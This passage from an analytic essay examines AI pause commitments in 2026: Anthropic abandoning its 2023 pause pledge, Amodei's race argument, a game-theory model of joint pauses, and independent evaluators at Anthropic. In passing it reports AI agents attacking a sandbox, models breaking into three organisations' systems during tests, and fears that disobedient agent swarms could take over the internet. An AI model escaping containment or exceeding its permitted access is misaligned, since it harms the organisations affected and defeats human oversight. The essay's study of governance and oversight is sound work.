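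The proposal would improve on what happened in July, when OpenAI's tests continued because nobody in charge had seen a strong enough reason to stop them. If the company had needed a safety case, it would have had to give a reason for continuing. But the evidence for that reason could have been wrong. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the break-in and believed it was sound, so a safety case written in June would probably have relied on it. Someone outside the company would have had to attack the sandbox, as OpenAI's own agents did in September, to find the mistake.

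Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, considers cases where someone other than the company wants to order the stop. He argues that lawmakers have to decide who may stop an AI system, what evidence justifies stopping it and when it may start again, but that they treat stopping as an engineering problem that needs only a reliable off switch. He surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains what a company must preserve after a stop or when it may resume. He finds that no American law gives anyone a general power to halt an AI system. When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models withdrawn from foreigners in June 2026, it used an export-control order.

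An official with such a power would still need evidence to justify using it, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it but couldn't tell who. Services Australia didn't know that anyone had been in its portal. OpenAI held the records that explained both intrusions, as well as the test results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator who wanted to halt OpenAI's training in August would have had to build the case mainly from material that OpenAI chose to share. The company shared a good deal and let METR and Redwood investigate, but a less open company could have kept quiet. It would also have had less reason to search its old records, which is the same problem that arose with 3M's blood tests.

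Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. He also thinks developers should have to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and officials should be able to order the companies that supply the computing to make emergency stops. The right of access seems the most urgent, because officials can't use a power to stop well if they learn of a danger only when the company writes to them. But more people would then handle sensitive material about how to attack computers, and evaluators would need security almost as good as OpenAI's. Those are reasons to limit who gets access and to vet them carefully. Australia's planned regulator, which would run its own tests on models and inspect companies' safeguards during development, may be an early trial of the idea.

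## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was dropped

During 2026 OpenAI judged for itself when a danger was serious enough to stop work and when it could resume. Its closest rival, Anthropic, had tried to settle such questions in advance by promising in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stops alone could leave everyone less safe. If Anthropic is right, people who know their project is dangerous may sometimes have a duty to continue it.

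### The pledge of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't likely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

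Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model outgrew the safeguards in place. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used to train it, and it designed the tests to give a warning some way below the next level. If the warning came before the next level's safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and study how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next level, they wouldn't resume until they had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, they would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

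The pledge therefore set conditions for ending a pause as well as for starting one, as the biologists' 1974 letter had done. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to keep supplying customers with its existing models in the meantime. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

None of this depended on what other companies did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It did say it might loosen its rules in one emergency, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

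### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. Its own plans include a public list of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It will also publish reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks.

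Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, which is the case people worry about most.

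In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't restore the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it itself finds reasonable.

### The company's reasons

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said its danger thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

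Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the results were ambiguous, which made them less persuasive, and Anthropic found that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models need. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

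Anthropic deserves credit for refusing to make the higher levels easy to comply with, which would have kept its promise only on paper. But the reasons in its post support revising the thresholds more than dropping the pause, because a pledge to stop until the safeguards exist matters most when they are hard to build. The decision seems to rest mainly on the policy's argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

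By publishing the pledge, Anthropic had also taken on a duty from undertaking. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the original had read as an unconditional policy, and that making it conditional on other companies was a massive change. In Anthropic's defence, the 2023 text provided for updates with the board's approval, and the company announced the change openly before reaching the higher levels. That is much better than breaking a promise quietly. Still, a right to revise the details of a promise doesn't obviously include removing its main part. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge has a fair complaint.

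### The argument for carrying on

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained why he thinks the company should stay in the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Together with the policy, his essay suggests this argument:

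1. Other developers will build dangerous AI whether or not this company does.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how they build it.
3. A careful developer at the front makes the whole industry's AI safer.
4. If the careful developer stops alone, it loses that influence and less careful developers set the pace.
5. So stopping alone would make AI more dangerous for everyone.
6. A company has a duty to prevent such harm if it can.
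7. So stopping alone would breach its duty.

This argument would oblige a company to stay, so it goes further than the argument from replaceability that Google could have used over Project Maven, which could at most excuse a company for staying.

Other developers will probably build dangerous AI whatever Anthropic does, but Anthropic may affect when they do it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. By that reasoning, even a few months' delay caused by Anthropic's departure would have some value, which the first step leaves out. The outcome could also still change. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so governments could still restrain every developer if they acted soon.

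Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice. He is surely right that safeguards and training methods make a difference to today's models. It is less clear that care would be enough for AI far more capable than people, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such AI. If nobody knows how to build it safely, a careful developer may be only a little less dangerous than a careless one. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice this in time.

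There is good evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such policies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But publishing a safety policy is a far smaller sacrifice than a long pause, so this kind of influence may not spread the precautions that demand the most. Amodei concedes in a footnote that such influence still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

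The claim that a company loses its influence by stopping is more convincing for a permanent stop than for a pause. A company that pauses training keeps its models, staff and customers, as the 2023 policy assumed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. The company still made a record-breaking stock market debut in November. It could evidently survive four months of acting cautiously on its own, although holding back a finished model probably sets a company back less than not training the next one.

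The sixth step relies only on a duty from capacity. Anthropic also has a duty from contribution, because it builds some of the models that might cause a catastrophe. As with Google's work on Maven, a worse rival doesn't cancel that duty. The 2023 footnote reflected this, since Anthropic refused to let other companies' risks excuse its own. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead considers the total risk from everyone's models. It still partly recognises the duty, since it promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risk, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report.

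### Three objections and the replies

Every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each think the other four are careless, all five will race, and each will give the others a reason to continue. Anthropic can correctly reply that one of the five may really be the most careful, and that the others' mistaken claims wouldn't make that company's claim false. But Anthropic's rivals may be just as confident, so it can't treat its own confidence as evidence and has to show outsiders something they can check.

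Taking part in the race also speeds it up. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. The reply is that a company in front can use its lead to slow down when caution matters most, as version 3.0 promises. But Anthropic would first need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It will rarely have such evidence if its own progress has spurred its competitors on, so it may never feel able to give up its lead.

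The people deciding which company is careful have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's executives would lose a lot of money and influence if they concluded that they should stop, particularly now that investors can buy its shares. Coxon, who had no Anthropic shares at stake, objected to the race itself. Other people should check the executives' judgement because of this interest, though it doesn't prove them wrong, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

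### A game with two companies

Under its new promises, Anthropic has a duty to pause only if its competitors are also safe or far behind. A simple game shows why a company might accept a duty that depends on others in this way. Two companies each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how good each result is for a company.

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
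|---|---|---|
| **This company pauses** | 4 for each | 0 for this company, 3 for the other |
| **This company races** | 3 for this company, 0 for the other | 2 for each |

Both companies do best if they both pause. If one is sure that the other will pause, it should pause too, because it gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing. If it is sure that the other will race, it should race, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

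Let *p* be the chance that the other company pauses. A company that pauses can expect 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and one that races can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds. For example, if the chance is 50 percent, pausing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, while at 80 percent pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

So two companies can both want a joint pause and still race, because each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to stop. A joint pause is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals are each independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. That is just too low if one company can spoil the pause by continuing to race.

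The required chance also depends on the other payoffs. If a company that pauses alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because customers reward it for caution, it needs only a 50 percent chance that the other will join it. The same is true if a company that races while the other pauses gets 2 instead of 3 because of a fine. A company that accepts only a conditional duty to pause can therefore try to make a joint pause more likely while it waits, for instance by letting its rivals verify what it does. This matters because no company will stop if each promises only to stop after the others have.

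The model leaves out a good deal, including that real companies can pause for two weeks, see whether anyone follows, and start again without losing much. Its most serious omission is everyone outside the companies. The people an AI catastrophe would kill aren't players in the game, and the payoffs count only what the companies gain and lose.

Suppose that outsiders lose 10 if both companies race and 7 if only one does. A company that is certain its rival will race gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Once it counts the outsiders' losses, pausing is worth 0 − 7 = −7 and racing is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so it should pause even though its rival won't. Anthropic argued on the assumption that outsiders would be worse off if only the careless company raced. If they would lose 12, pausing alone is worth −12, which is worse than −8, and Anthropic should carry on. Which assumption is right depends on how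 much safer a careful developer makes everyone else's AI, and that can't be worked out from the game.

### Employees and executives call for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and that they wanted tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter couldn't bind the companies, but it may have made each one think the others were more likely to slow down, since a firm is more likely to do so if its own researchers want to.

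At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI's first pause, the pause covered only part of the company's training, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

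Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him, and he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally disobedient agents could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

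He proposed three steps. Every leading developer would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements raise legal problems. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

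Letting evaluators in could make a joint pause more likely, because a company has less to fear from pausing if someone trustworthy can tell it whether its rivals have stopped. Barnett similarly argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so restraint will last only if each country can verify what the others are doing.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk's remark gives other companies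 a reason to lower their estimate of *p*, since a firm that keeps its discoveries private is still racing.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, which Joe Benton had joined in August, was the first to get this kind of access. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove certain information, but they may publicly question that decision. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA adds that experts question the independence of evaluators chosen by the companies.

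METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that METR's staff could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry for a company trying to slow the race, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's word.

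METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. The two measures may use different baselines, but Anthropic appears to be nearing the level at which its remaining promises to delay could apply.

### What Anthropic had done by December

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Under one proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

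The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models as well.

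By the standards that the biologists' pauses suggest, this delay did fairly well in its purpose and in the work done during it, since Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment and moved people onto the task. It did worse on the rule for restarting, because Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to investors in October as a business risk. But the same article acknowledges that a false statement to investors could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

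Outsiders would find the 14-day wait even harder to verify. Barnett explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. A large training run would therefore be much easier for inspectors to notice than a team using a finished model for forbidden research. Anthropic also exempts safety and security work from the wait, so someone has to decide whether a project qualifies. Evaluators inside the company could help with this, if Anthropic gives them enough access.

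Whether a company is doing enough can partly be calculated. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that, once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of models might bring it to a decisive level. Waiting 14 days with each generation would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's wait falls far short of that, though it might grow, and Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

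A law would let Anthropic wait longer without giving American rivals an advantage, because they would have to wait too. It wouldn't bind developers in China. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither country can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.
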